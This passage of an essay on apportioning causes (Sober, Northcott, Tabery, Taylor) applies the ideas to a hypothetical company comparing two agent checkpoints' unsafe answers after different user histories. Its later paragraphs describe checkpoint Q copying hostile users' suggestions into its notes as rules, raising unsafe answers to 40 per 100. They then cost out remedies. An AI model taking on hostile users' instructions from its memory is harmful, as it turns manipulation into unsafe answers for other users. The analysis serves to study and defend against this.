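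According to Northcott, Sober contrasted the corn plant with a particle pushed by both gravity and electricity. Each force adds its own acceleration, so we can ask how much came from each. We can't do this for the plant's height, because its genes produce no height without an environment. Sober concluded that different sciences divide responsibility among causes in different ways.

Northcott thinks one definition covers both cases, as long as we say what we are comparing the cause with. His strongest example is a farmer who can afford either better seed or better fertiliser. If the new seed would add 2.5 cm to the average height of her plants and the new fertiliser would add 7.5 cm, she should buy the fertiliser. If the shops instead offer seed that adds 5 cm and fertiliser that adds 3 cm, she should buy the seed. The ranking changes with what she can buy, and interaction plays no part because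 the effects of seed and fertiliser add in this example.

Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, sees a longer-running disagreement behind these arguments. Some scientists have asked how much of the variation in a trait each cause explains, and others have asked how the causes produce the trait. He argues that interaction connects the two questions. When the effects of two causes aren't additive, the difference one makes depends on the other, so researchers have a reason to look for the mechanism that links them.

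Tabery uses Cooper and Zubek's maze experiment to show what this involves. The variance between the average scores of the six groups of rats was 680, of which 490 was associated with upbringing, 85 with strain and 105 with their interaction. Cooper and Zubek also suggested a mechanism. Perhaps a rat's brain needs a certain amount of stimulation to develop well, and "dull" rats need more than "bright" ones. An ordinary cage would then provide enough for the bright rats but not the dull ones, an enriched cage enough for both, and a bare cage enough for neither.

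This explains the pattern and can be tested, for example by raising rats with several intermediate levels of stimulation. A company could investigate the 28 extra unsafe answers the same way. It might find that both checkpoints read the hostile users' messages, but only Q copies their suggestions into its notes as rules to follow.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, warns that such mechanisms can be hard to find, and criticises Lewontin for making the search look easy. Many of Lewontin's graphs show how a trait responds to one measurable condition, such as temperature. But often researchers know only that plants grew better in one location than another. In Taylor's example, one plant variety is 0 to 4 units taller than another, depending on the soil. Location explains 69% of the variance, but researchers can't tell from this which feature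 of the soil matters, or whether the same genes matter in each soil.

"History Y" is a label of this kind. The history may contain thousands of messages, and the company knows only that together they do far more harm to Q than to P. To find out which ones matter, it has to replay the history with some messages removed.

### Questions with answers

The company can't say what fraction of Q's change came from training, but it can answer more specific questions by comparing the four combinations.

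**Would this checkpoint have changed with another history?** Q goes from 0 unsafe answers to 40 with history Y, but only to 10 with history X. Most of the change therefore required history Y, but some of it would have happened with history X too.

**Would another checkpoint have changed with this history?** With history Y, P goes only from 0 to 2. A company that had released P would hardly have noticed a problem and might have wrongly concluded that hostile users do little harm.

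**Over what range does the answer hold?** Q gives more unsafe answers than P with both histories, so the company has some reason to expect Q to be worse in similar deployments. It has much less reason to expect a gap of any particular size, since the gap is 10 with one history and 38 with the other. If a new customer's work resembles neither history, the company should run both checkpoints through a sample of that work and add the results to the table as a new column. It should also add a row for any third checkpoint it plans to release.

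**Which intervention works, and at what cost?** Suppose replacing Q with P costs $1.9 million, while clearing the agent's notes and restricting what it can save costs $600,000. Replacing Q prevents 38 unsafe answers per 100 questions, at $50,000 for each one. The cheaper remedy prevents 30, at $20,000 for each one, if it makes Q behave as it does with history X.

The cheaper remedy is better value, but it leaves 10 unsafe answers. If the company can't accept more than 5, it has to replace Q, which leaves only 2 even if the notes stay. Doing both would eliminate all the unsafe answers in this test, but once the company has dealt with the notes, replacing Q prevents only 10 more, at $190,000 each.

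The company should test a remedy before relying on these figures. Clearing the notes will return Q to 10 unsafe answers only if history Y acted entirely through the notes and not also through further training.
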